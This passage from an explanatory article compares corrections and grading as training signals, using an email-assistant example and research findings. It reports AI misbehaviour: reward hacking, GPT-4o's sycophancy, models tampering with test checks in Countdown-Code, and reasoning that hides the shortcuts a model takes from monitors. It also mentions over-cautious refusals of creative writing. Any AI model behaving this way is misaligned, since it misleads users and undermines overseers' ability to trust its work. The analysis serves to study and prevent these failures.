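graded attempts. One simple way to estimate the number it saves is to assume that its main use is to supply an answer that passes. A learner with a pass rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average to find such an answer itself, so the correction is cheaper when p is below 1/N.

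The table applies this to the prices above. It uses the price of a demonstration for C and includes A only in the last row.

| Setting | Grades a correction must replace | Correction is cheaper if the pass rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | 2.1 | 48% |
| People, short answers | 0.7 to 1.5 | 67 to 100% |
| Professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues | 4.2 | 24% |
| Professional tasks, Mercor | 7.5 to 25 | 4 to 13% |
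| Professional tasks with an automatic grader | 26 to 44 | 2 to 4% |

The last row uses a $361 correction and Mechanize's figure of $7.50 per attempt, and spreads the $200 to $2,000 price of a task over 320 attempts. The result is close to the 2 to 3% minimum pass rate that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want for reinforcement learning tasks, though they want to avoid tasks on which every attempt fails.

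These thresholds are rough. The learner may learn more from a success in its own words than from one written by the overseer, which would favour grading. But one lucky success doesn't make the learner reliable, and the learner may need many more attempts. If the overseer has to review a professional attempt before redoing it, the correction costs $447 instead of $361 and must replace 5.2 grades to break even.

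Correcting compares better with grading when the edit is small. Suppose the user takes 20 seconds to read the email to Ms Okafor and check the calendar, then either 1 second to click thumbs down or 5 seconds to change the date. The edit takes 25 seconds in total and the grade takes 21, so the edit only has to be as useful as about 1.2 grades to justify the time. In both cases, most of the time goes to finding out that the date is wrong.

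When the user edits the email because they need to send it, the developer doesn't pay for those 25 seconds. The developer still has to store the edit, remove private information, filter out bad examples and train on the rest, but this can cost very little per example, so an edit can be worth using even if it replaces less than one paid grade. A thumbs down from a user is just as cheap for the developer, but only the edit gives the user a usable email.

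## What mistakes do overseers make when they correct and when they grade?

An edit that takes only five seconds still isn't worth making if it is wrong. A user who changes "12" to "14" may have misremembered the date, and a user who clicks thumbs up may never have checked it. Honest mistakes like these end up in the training data even if the learner doesn't exploit them.

### Corrections limited by skill

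A learner that copies corrections has no guarantee of doing better than the person who made them. DAgger's guarantee limits how much worse than the overseer the learner can perform, and the limit depends on the learner's errors. Better training can reduce those errors, but the overseer's own performance, which is the baseline, stays the same however many corrections the overseer supplies.

People can also recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, had seven people find routes across a grid of coloured squares, where each colour was worth a known reward. Their choices between two routes were close to optimal, but they found it harder to steer a route themselves because the researchers had made the controls slippery. That difficulty was artificial, but many people can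 tell that an email sounds wrong without being able to write a better one.

### Right answers that the learner can't know

An accurate correction can still teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the user hears by phone that the review has moved to Friday 15 May and edits the email to match, but the calendar still lists it for Thursday. Training on that edit makes the assistant more likely to write a date it had no way to find. It may learn to write dates that aren't in the calendar, and most of those will be wrong.

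The same can happen with general knowledge. *PRISM* (2026) summarises the usual worry that imitation pushes a model to reproduce, with confidence, answers that go beyond what it reliably knows. Much of the evidence goes back to a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts made models get familiar ones wrong.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They asked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and kept only the facts it got right every time or never. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts of each kind. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it memorised the facts it hadn't known. When they trained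 it only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts reduce a model's accuracy mainly by interfering with similar facts it has already stored. They taught a model which country each of 10,000 invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model knew nothing about either kind, so if the cause were a habit of answering whether or not it knows, both kinds should have reduced accuracy equally. But accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 percentage points with the realistic names and only 2.1 with the codes. With a million invented places, it fell by 39 points with the names and at most 4 with the codes.

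That explains why a model forgets what it knew, but a model can also make things up about subjects it never knew well. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Stick to What You Know*. They split about 3,500 crowd-sourced answers into separate claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim, and had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. Of the factual claims that ordinary fine-tuning would have trained the model to make, about a fifth were unknown to it by this test.

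Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in the training answers, but kept the same prompts and the same number of examples in which the model declined to answer. Afterwards they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Factual claims in training that the model knew | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
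| All | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Compared with the model trained on half-known claims, the one trained only on known claims made about 4,000 fewer unsupported claims and about 1,600 fewer supported ones. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the known-claims model's training refusals matched the limits of its knowledge, which is probably why it refused much more often. This looks like a learned habit of answering or declining, so Kaplan and colleagues' result doesn't rule out such a habit as the explanation for unfamiliar subjects. But the experiment covers only one base model, and the training answers also contained fewer claims when none were known.

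The remedies have drawbacks. Removing unknown claims from the training answers made the model too cautious. In a separate test, it refused 30 of 541 requests, mostly ones for creative writing. Training the model on its own answers doesn't solve the problem either, since those answers contain its mistakes. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, 34% of biographical claims were supported after this training, against 36% after ordinary fine-tuning.

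If the developer wants the model to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues suggest penalising it when its probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. This reduced the loss on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a remedy that takes fewer resources: adding a small number of known facts late in training.

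### Anchoring and bad timing

An overseer who edits a draft may keep wording they would never have chosen themselves, a mistake called anchoring. An anchored user no longer notices that the greeting is too casual, unlike the hurried user, who knows it is but fixes only the date.

The teacher model in Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments did something similar, in that its answers stayed closer to the student's draft when it had seen it. People editing emails may be more or less influenced than a model writing code. A developer could measure the influence by having some overseers edit drafts and others write from scratch. If 90% of the emails written from scratch opened with "Dear" and only 60% of the edited ones did, the drafts would be the likely cause of the difference.

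Like hurried editing, anchoring does more harm when the learner imitates the edited text than when it trains on a preference for the edit over the draft.

Corrections can also come at the wrong time. Late corrections, as with HG-DAgger, teach the learner how to recover but not how to avoid trouble. The problem is worse if the developer treats every step before the intervention as approved. If the assistant opens the old calendar entry at step 3 and the user steps in at step 8, steps 3 to 7 become examples to copy. Lauffer and colleagues' coding student lost nearly all of its improvement when it also copied its own turns from before the takeover. Those takeovers came at random moments, but a late intervention would leave the same kind of steps in the data.

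Overseers can also step in too often. Suppose the learner makes a mistake on 5% of its steps, and the overseer corrects all of these but also changes 10% of the good steps out of habit or taste. About two thirds of the corrections are then unnecessary. If the learner only copies them, they do little harm, because the overseer's version is fine too. But if training makes the original action less likely as well as making the new one more likely, it penalises the learner for many good steps.

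### What graders miss and what they like

Graders disagree with one another partly because they make mistakes. If two graders each pick the better of two drafts 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 75% of pairs. Random mistakes like these shrink the quality differences that a reward model learns but don't usually reverse them. For example, if everyone would prefer the same draft but 10% of the labels are wrong, 90% of the labels still favor that draft, which corresponds to a quality gap of 2.2 in its favor under the Bradley–Terry model.

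Disagreement about taste is harder to deal with. If half the graders like formal greetings and half like casual ones, the reward model learns no preference, even though every grader has one.

Mistakes that graders share don't average out either. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe several. Graders whose job is to select text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers with little content. Many graders are paid per example, which gives them a reason to work less carefully. A developer may also hire graders because they agree with the researchers' judgements, which makes the labels more consistent but could lead them all to make the same mistakes.

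Some faults are hard to see. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people looking for critical errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of them, even with unlimited time. Someone grading an email may see only the text and not the calendar. They then can't tell whether "Thursday 14 May" or "Tuesday 12 May" is correct, so they grade what they can see, such as the tone.

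Graders who miss errors also reward confident guesses too much. Suppose the assistant is unsure which of two calendar entries is current, and the date it favours is right 60% of the time. It could state that date, or say that it found two entries and ask which is right. A grader who notices every error approves the confident answer 60% of the time, while one who misses half the errors approves it 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). If both approve the question 70% of the time, the careful grader favours asking and the less careful one favours guessing, even though neither values confidence for its own sake.

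Human graders may favor answers that sound confident or agree with them. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can earn them better grades. They also discuss sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they already believe. Training on human feedback can make sycophancy worse, but models also show it before such training, so graders' preference for agreement may explain only part of it.

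Length can mislead in a similar way. A grader with little time may take a long answer as a sign of care, because checking whether each sentence is useful takes longer than seeing that the answer is long.

### How far should the learner trust its overseer?

A learner that infers the overseer's goal from feedback has to assume something about how reliable the overseer is. Jeon and colleagues' formula represents this reliability as β, where 0 means the overseer chooses at random and a large value means they nearly always choose the best option. Many researchers set β to 1 for every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does much more harm than underestimating it.

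For example, suppose the assistant is considering two possible goals. The formal draft is better by 3 under one, and the casual draft is better by 3 under the other. The overseer prefers the formal draft but clicks on the casual one by mistake. If the assistant assumes β = 1, this click multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong goal by about 20. If it assumes β = 0.1, the odds rise by only 35%. An assistant that assumes β = 0.1 also learns more slowly from correct clicks, and needs ten of them to shift the odds by the same factor of 20. But it ends up with the right goal, and has more chance to recover from mistakes.

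Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating β separately for each kind of feedback. The overseer first gives feedback on practice tasks where the goal is known, which shows how often their feedback departs from that goal. Estimating β this way also helped with some mistakes that weren't random. For simulated people who were short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the best moment of a route, it cut the learner's loss from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true goal and 1 is no better than acting at random. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen, because their mistakes didn't resemble any level of random error.

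An overseer's reliability also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a demonstration carried more information than a comparison if the overseer was reliable, but less if they were very unreliable, even when they were equally unreliable at both. An overseer giving a demonstration can do anything, and an unreliable one will often do something that reveals little about their goal. In a comparison, the learner can offer just two options that differ in an important way, so even an unreliable choice between them is some evidence of the goal.

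This weakens the case for always starting with demonstrations. The best learner in Jeon and colleagues' simulation started that way, but its overseer never made a mistake. A user who writes poorly might teach the assistant more by choosing between two good drafts. The exact crossover point doesn't apply to other tasks, since it depends on the available options and the scale of the rewards.

### Adding the same noise to different signals

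Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which assign a value to a typical situation and action), and comparisons between descriptions. They trained reward models on up to 10,000 examples of each kind, then used these models to train simulated robots and vehicles.

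To imitate human error, the researchers added roughly comparable amounts of random noise to each kind of feedback. Ratings moved up or down the scale, comparisons flipped most often when the two options were close, and demonstrations contained slightly wrong actions. As the noise grew, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons moved furthest from the true reward, while those trained on descriptions stayed closer. Models trained on demonstrations matched the true reward less well to begin with and changed less.

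Demonstrations don't necessarily tolerate error better in general. Metz and colleagues trained the reward model only to prefer demonstrations to random behaviour, not to copy them, and a slightly clumsy demonstration is still much better than random behaviour. How closely a reward model matched the true reward was a poor guide to how well the robot performed. Moderate noise sometimes improved the results, particularly for corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

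The results also varied between tasks. The simulation used only random noise, with no equivalent of a grader who always prefers longer answers, so it doesn't show which signal a shared bias would harm most.

### Treating a correction as a region

Mistaken corrections do much more harm when the system is trained to copy them. *From Action Labels to Sets* presents a method called CLIC that assumes less about each correction. If a person moves a robot's arm to the left, CLIC treats the robot's own action as wrong and assumes that a good action lies somewhere in a region on the corrected side, not necessarily at the new position. Training starts from what the robot already tends to do and makes actions in that region more probable. One correction may leave many poor actions in the region, but later corrections rule more of them out.

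In one version, the region is a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. The researchers compared it with Diffusion Policy, a strong method that copies each corrected action exactly. A script acted as the overseer in four simulated tasks, such as picking up a can.

| Corrections | Copying the exact action | CLIC with a cone |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 96% | 95% |
| With random errors | 34% | 91% |
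| Direction only, not distance | 1.5% | 93% |
| One of two arms at a time (one task) | 90% | 99% |

The figures are average success rates. When corrections are accurate, CLIC's caution gives it no advantage, but it does almost as well as copying. The third row is a little unfair to copying, because each correction there was only a small step in the right direction, and the copying method treated it as the final answer. Such corrections also go out of date. "A little further left" helps at first, but once the robot has moved far enough, the old target holds it back.

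The region has to suit the kind of mistake. Another version of CLIC uses a circle around the corrected action. It did slightly better than the cone with accurate corrections, but failed completely when people gave only a direction, because the right action was usually outside the circle. Some parts of an email, such as dates, don't suit a region at all. "Good morning, Ms Okafor" is an acceptable alternative to "Dear Ms Okafor", but 13 May is not an acceptable alternative to 14 May.

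A second source of evidence can also limit the damage from bad corrections. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained game-playing and driving programs on occasional corrections and a rough automatic score called a proxy reward. When half of the simulated overseer's corrections were random actions, the programs could still do significantly better than the overseer. In most cases they also coped with overseers who were poor at choosing which steps to correct.

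Jiang and colleagues then collected 500 corrections from real people for each of two tasks. In the driving task, the proxy reward penalised only crashes. A learner that only copied the corrections crashed in 41% of its runs, while one that also used the proxy reward crashed in 22% and drove slightly faster. Part of the gap is due to the small number of corrections. Jiang and colleagues argue that corrections and the proxy reward help each other because they tend to be wrong in different situations. A score and an overseer that both rely on the same outdated calendar would tend to be wrong in the same situations, so they would not help each other in this way.

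### How the mistakes come to light

A checker can find many bad corrections by looking at one example at a time. Anyone with the calendar can check "Thursday 14 May" in an edited email, and a developer can run corrected code before training on it. If an edit is wrong, the checker can fix or delete that example.

When the learner lacks the overseer's knowledge, the developer can't find the problem just by reading the corrections, because the corrections themselves are right. The developer also has to test the learner, as Becker and colleagues did with five questions per claim. A late intervention also looks fine on its own, so the developer has to read the steps before it to see that it came too late.

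A biased grade rarely looks wrong by itself. If a grader prefers the longer of two emails, the longer one may be better. The bias shows only across many pairs of emails that differ in length but are otherwise equally good. If graders choose the longer email in 55% of such pairs, a developer needs about 780 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. Finding such pairs is also difficult, because someone has to judge whether the emails are equally good.

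To measure how often graders miss hidden faults, the developer can mix emails with a known wrong date in with the ordinary ones and count how many of them the graders approve. If they approve 50 out of 100, about half of such mistakes are getting through. Having three people grade every email wouldn't reveal this if none of them opens the calendar, and their agreement might make the grades look trustworthy.

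## Can the learner exploit the signal?

Graders who miss half of all wrong dates do more damage once an assistant trains on their grades. They approve emails with well-hidden mistakes more often than emails with obvious ones, so training makes hidden mistakes more common. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the score rises but the learner isn't doing what the developer wanted the score to measure. The learner doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including those that score highly by mistake.

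### Why harder training finds more flaws

Suppose the three drafts to Ms Okafor, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, are joined by a fourth, a long, flattering email with the wrong date. Its true quality is 0, but the reward model gives it 5 because the graders liked warm emails and rarely opened the calendar. The assistant initially writes this draft once in a thousand attempts. The table shows the effect of weakening β, the penalty for drifting from the original model. The last column compares the result with training on the true quality at the same β.

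| β | Share of flattering drafts | Average grade | Average true quality | Quality lost to the flawed grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 4.4% | 2.14 | 1.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3.61 | 1.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 4.94 | 0.10 | 2.90 |

The flawed reward model is nearly as good as a perfect one when the penalty is strong, but a weak penalty leaves the assistant worse than it started. The average grade rises all the way down the table, so a developer who looked only at the grade would choose the worst model.

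Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse this loss in general. Let N be the reward model's error, which is the grade it gives an answer minus the answer's true quality. The model that results from training on the flawed grade r̃ is related to the one that would result from training on the true quality r* by

$$\pi_{\tilde r}(y \mid x) = \pi_{r^*}(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{N(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}\big[e^{N(x,y)/\beta}\big]}$$

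An error of 5 multiplies the odds of the flattering draft over a correctly graded one by 148 when β is 1 and by about 485 million when β is 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. In the table, the loss grows roughly tenfold each of the first two times β is halved, then levels off because it cannot exceed 3 points of quality.

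The formula describes a learner that reaches the exact optimum. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on summaries and safety, PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of it, so a real learner may find the flaws more slowly than the formula implies.

A developer can reduce the error by averaging several reward models. If only one of five overrates the flattering draft by 5, the average overrates it by 1. At β = 0.5, that multiplies the draft's odds by 7 instead of 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average approaches the performance of a perfect reward model at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models, provided the models' errors cancel out on average. If all five models learned from graders who never opened the calendar, they would share the error and averaging would not remove it.

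### Flattery that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

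Changes that look harmless separately can together make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and the flattering one 0.5, while on thumbs data the honest reply scores 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If thumbs data makes up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.62. But if another new signal gives the same scores as thumbs data and also gets 30%, leaving 40% for the main reward, the flattering reply wins by 0.74 to 0.68.

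OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, and calls its account an early assessment. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small group of users also went well. Such trials partly measure thumbs up and thumbs down, so the trial shared some of the flaw in the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

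In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can click thumbs up seconds after reading a reply, before finding out whether the advice was good. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI still finds the data useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But using only the thumbs down wouldn't remove the problem, because people may also click it when a reply correctly tells them they are wrong.

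### Training on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Penalising a model for discussing a shortcut in its reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning shortcuts while still using them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), estimates the effect of training on written reasoning from a small run that wasn't part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

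If the 26% fairly measures the change in how many shortcuts the model took, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Most of the drop in mentions therefore didn't come from better behaviour.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change, and a reason not to penalise what a model writes there. Unpenalised reasoning can still be incomplete, since the model already left out about one shortcut in nine at the start.

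### Copying gives the learner nothing to raise

When an overseer changes "12" to "14" and the learner trains to copy the edit, the target is "14" with a weight of 1. The learner can't change the target or the weight by what it writes. It can improve on this example only by making "14" more probable, so it gains nothing from writing a flattering email unless an overseer has written one for it to copy.

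The learner still copies mistakes in the corrections, but roughly in proportion to how common they are. If 1% of the corrected emails contain a wrong date, a learner that copies them perfectly will write a wrong date about 1% of the time. In the earlier table, by contrast, grading raised a draft from 0.1% of the assistant's output to 97%.

This protection depends on the developer not using agreement with the overseer as a score. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the overseer is easy to agree with once the car has gone over the cliff. Copying the overseer doesn't push the car over, but a developer who trains several versions and keeps the one that agrees most often could end up choosing one that drives off.

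### Raising a teacher's ratings

On-policy distillation resembles correction in that the teacher rates every token, but the student writes the text that the teacher rates. The average rating is highest when the two models' probabilities match. A student can achieve that by learning to reason like the teacher, or by writing text so predictable that both models predict the same next token.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found students doing the latter. On a fixed set of maths problems, the share of answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

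The teacher made this worse by giving loops almost no correction, although anyone reading the whole answer would see that it is useless. After a phrase had repeated sixteen times, the divergence between teacher and student was 63 times smaller, and the teacher had become more confident about what came next. When Yu and colleagues had the teacher continue from the student's loops, always choosing its most probable token, it kept repeating the phrase in 93% of cases.

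*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a successful training run with one that collapsed. The table gives results on three years of AIME problems.

| Run | Model | Accuracy | Answers cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Successful | Student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
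| Successful | Student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Collapsed | Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Collapsed | Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Collapsed | Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher in the collapsed run almost never wrote overlong answers itself, so a developer couldn't have predicted the problem by reading its work. Nor could they have predicted it from the training loss, which settled as smoothly as in the successful run. But the problem was visible in the ratings before training began, when Cui and colleagues sorted the student's answers by average rating. In the successful run, the highest-rated answers were more often correct and tended to be shorter. In the collapsed run, they were longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct.

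In both runs, training made the student more likely to write text that it was already producing and that the teacher rated highly. Even the successful students solved no problem that the original student couldn't solve when Cui and colleagues gave it up to 1,024 attempts and checked the solutions by hand.

Ratings can mislead without any loops. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, compared teachers' ratings of right and wrong answers that a student had given to the same question. Depending on the task and the models, the teacher rated a wrong answer above a right one for 21.7% to 65.6% of questions. Larger teachers were only slightly better on maths, and they were worse on one set of difficult knowledge questions, where the figure rose from 59.7% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher to 65.6% with a 32-billion-parameter one. Length may partly explain these results,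 because the comparison adds up the ratings of all the tokens, so a long correct answer has more chances to lose points than a short wrong one.

Several remedies have worked in small experiments. Cui and colleagues excluded answers that hit the length limit from training. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about 10% of the student's answers contributed to training. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.5 and 2.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning the student on worked solutions beforehand avoided the collapse, and accuracy reached 16.4%, although that student also started out stronger.

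Yu and colleagues changed the ratings instead. Their method, TIDE, ignores tokens on which the two models already agree, which removes most of the influence of loops. It also limits the penalty for tokens the teacher finds very improbable, because the most negative 1% of tokens had produced nearly half of the total update. Finally, it directly raises the probability of tokens that the teacher favours but the student rarely writes. This makes TIDE more like correction, since the teacher supplies tokens that the student didn't produce. With a student very unlike its teacher, accuracy rose from 6.9% to about 20%, and answers became less than a third as long.

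### A few bad examples

Copying spreads mistakes roughly in proportion to how often they appear in the examples, but developers often follow it with training on scores, which can amplify them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with a simple task, in which a model has to combine some numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one program file and a second file checks it, but the model can change both files. The training score depends only on whether the check passes, while the researchers separately calculate whether the arithmetic is right.

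They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check, which is a common way to filter demonstrations. About 1.2% of these had passed because o4-mini had tampered with the task. The filter couldn't catch them because it used the same check that o4-mini had got around.

When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on the demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Immediately after fine-tuning, these models almost never cheated, as expected when so few of the demonstrations were bad examples. But during reinforcement learning, cheating became common in several of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of the final tests, and some models stopped solving problems they had been able to solve honestly.

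The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the bad demonstrations, nearly always interfered with the check. A smaller model that had learned to cheat from scores alone changed the problem to one it could solve. So a few demonstrations can supply a behaviour that the learner would rarely have tried, and scores can then reinforce it. A few worked solutions similarly helped Cai and colleagues' models with problems they couldn't solve.

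Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. But one of those two, Llama3.2-3B, reached about 80% when 5% of a smaller set of 2,000 examples were bad. That set had only 100 bad examples, fewer than the larger set, which suggests that their share mattered more than their number.

The obvious precaution is to filter demonstrations with a check that the demonstrator can't change. Here, recalculating the arithmetic would have removed every bad example. Email demonstrations would be harder to filter, because a flattering one may look like a good one.

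### Drafts that nobody bothers to fix

When the assistant is scored by how much users edit its emails, it can improve its score by writing good emails, or by writing emails whose faults users don't notice or don't bother to fix.

Suppose the assistant gets the date wrong in 20% of emails, and fixing it means changing two words. Users notice 90% of the wrong dates in short emails, but 30% in long emails where the date is in the middle.

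| Style | Average words changed per email | Emails sent with a wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Short, with a clear date | 0.36 | 2% |
| Long, with a buried date | 0.12 | 14% |

Users edit the long emails a third as much but send seven times as many wrong dates in them. Dividing the changes by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues do, would favour the long emails even more. This failure is a prediction from how the score works, and no one has reported it. The result also depends on what the system records when a user abandons a draft and starts again, because if it records no edits, the worst drafts get the best score.

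Training the assistant to imitate the edited emails wouldn't give it this incentive, although the assistant would also learn to copy the wrong dates that users missed. A developer who wants to use the score can have someone check a random tenth of the sent emails against the calendar, and count each missed date they find as 20 changed words. A missed date then counts as two changed words on average, the same as one that the user fixed, so burying the date no longer improves the score. An abandoned draft should count as completely rewritten.

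### Approving an action before its outcome is known

In some reward hacking, an early action makes a high score easier to get later. For example, the assistant might find two conflicting calendar entries but put only one in its notes. The final email then sounds certain, the user gives it a thumbs up, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives some of the credit to the incomplete notes.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes grading each action by its foreseeable merits instead. The overseer looks ahead and judges whether an action seems likely to help. The learner trains on that judgement and any immediate reward, but not on what happens later. An overseer who sees the assistant leave out a conflicting entry would disapprove, and the user's later thumbs up couldn't reverse that.

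In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, the model didn't learn this strategy. MONA also prevented multi-step reward hacking in two other simplified settings, a loan-review task and a small grid world.

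MONA gives up some of grading's main advantage, that a learner can discover good actions the overseer never thought of. It won't reinforce a strategy that pays off only after several steps if the overseer can't see why it would work. The overseer also has to forecast honestly. If they approve of whatever led to high scores in the past, later outcomes influence training again.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single action. A flattering reply can win approval as soon as the overseer reads it, so MONA alone wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's flattery.

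## What if the overseer cannot do the task well?

An overseer may be able to recognise a good email without being able to write one. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a coach who can help an athlete improve without being able to match the athlete's performance. If people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced, grading can teach a learner things its overseer couldn't have shown it.

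In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) present a plan for training advanced AI in which they explicitly assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". To train a reward model, the user has to know what a good email looks like, but not that the assistant should open the newer calendar entry to write one. An overseer who demonstrates the task has to know the right steps, so Leike and colleagues expect that an AI trained to copy people usually won't perform far better than those people. They want AI systems to be able to find solutions like AlphaGo's move 37, which no person would have recommended but which turned a game of Go in the program's favour.

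Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples of tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. A Sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Writing the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions. If the assistant only answers "yes" when asked whether the review is on Thursday, the user can't judge the answer without finding out the date. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user asks for an explanation. If the assistant adds that the newer calendar entry gives Thursday, the user can check that entry.

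### When judging is as hard as doing

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks examples like Sudoku are misleading because people choose them from problems whose answers are easy to check. As a counterexample, he points out that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

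In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, to whether checking work is generally easy. If it is, people can delegate work to AI systems and reject whatever is bad. Wentworth doubts that it is, partly because everyday goods such as keyboards and refrigerators have flaws that their buyers never notice. But such flaws only show that checking is imperfect, and a buyer would still find it much harder to build a better refrigerator than to check one.

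Christiano responds to the counterexample by arguing that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If a program is too obscure, the overseer can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. This works if the overseer knows they are unsure, but reward hacking can favour work that looks clear but is wrong. Wentworth makes a similar point about software security. A programmer can write secure code by sticking to methods they understand, while someone checking another person's code has to consider every way it might fail.

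Christiano agrees that confirming that a program is secure can be harder than writing a secure one. But he argues that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, for instance by carrying out the attack. He looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once explained. Wentworth is less confident. He notes that juries are often unreliable even though each side's lawyer can point out the flaws in the other's case, and that people wouldn't necessarily notice when checking had failed.

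Who is right depends on the task. Proofs checked by computer are the best case for grading. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so the overseer doesn't have to follow the proof, let alone find it. They only need to make sure the theorem they gave the checker is the one they meant.

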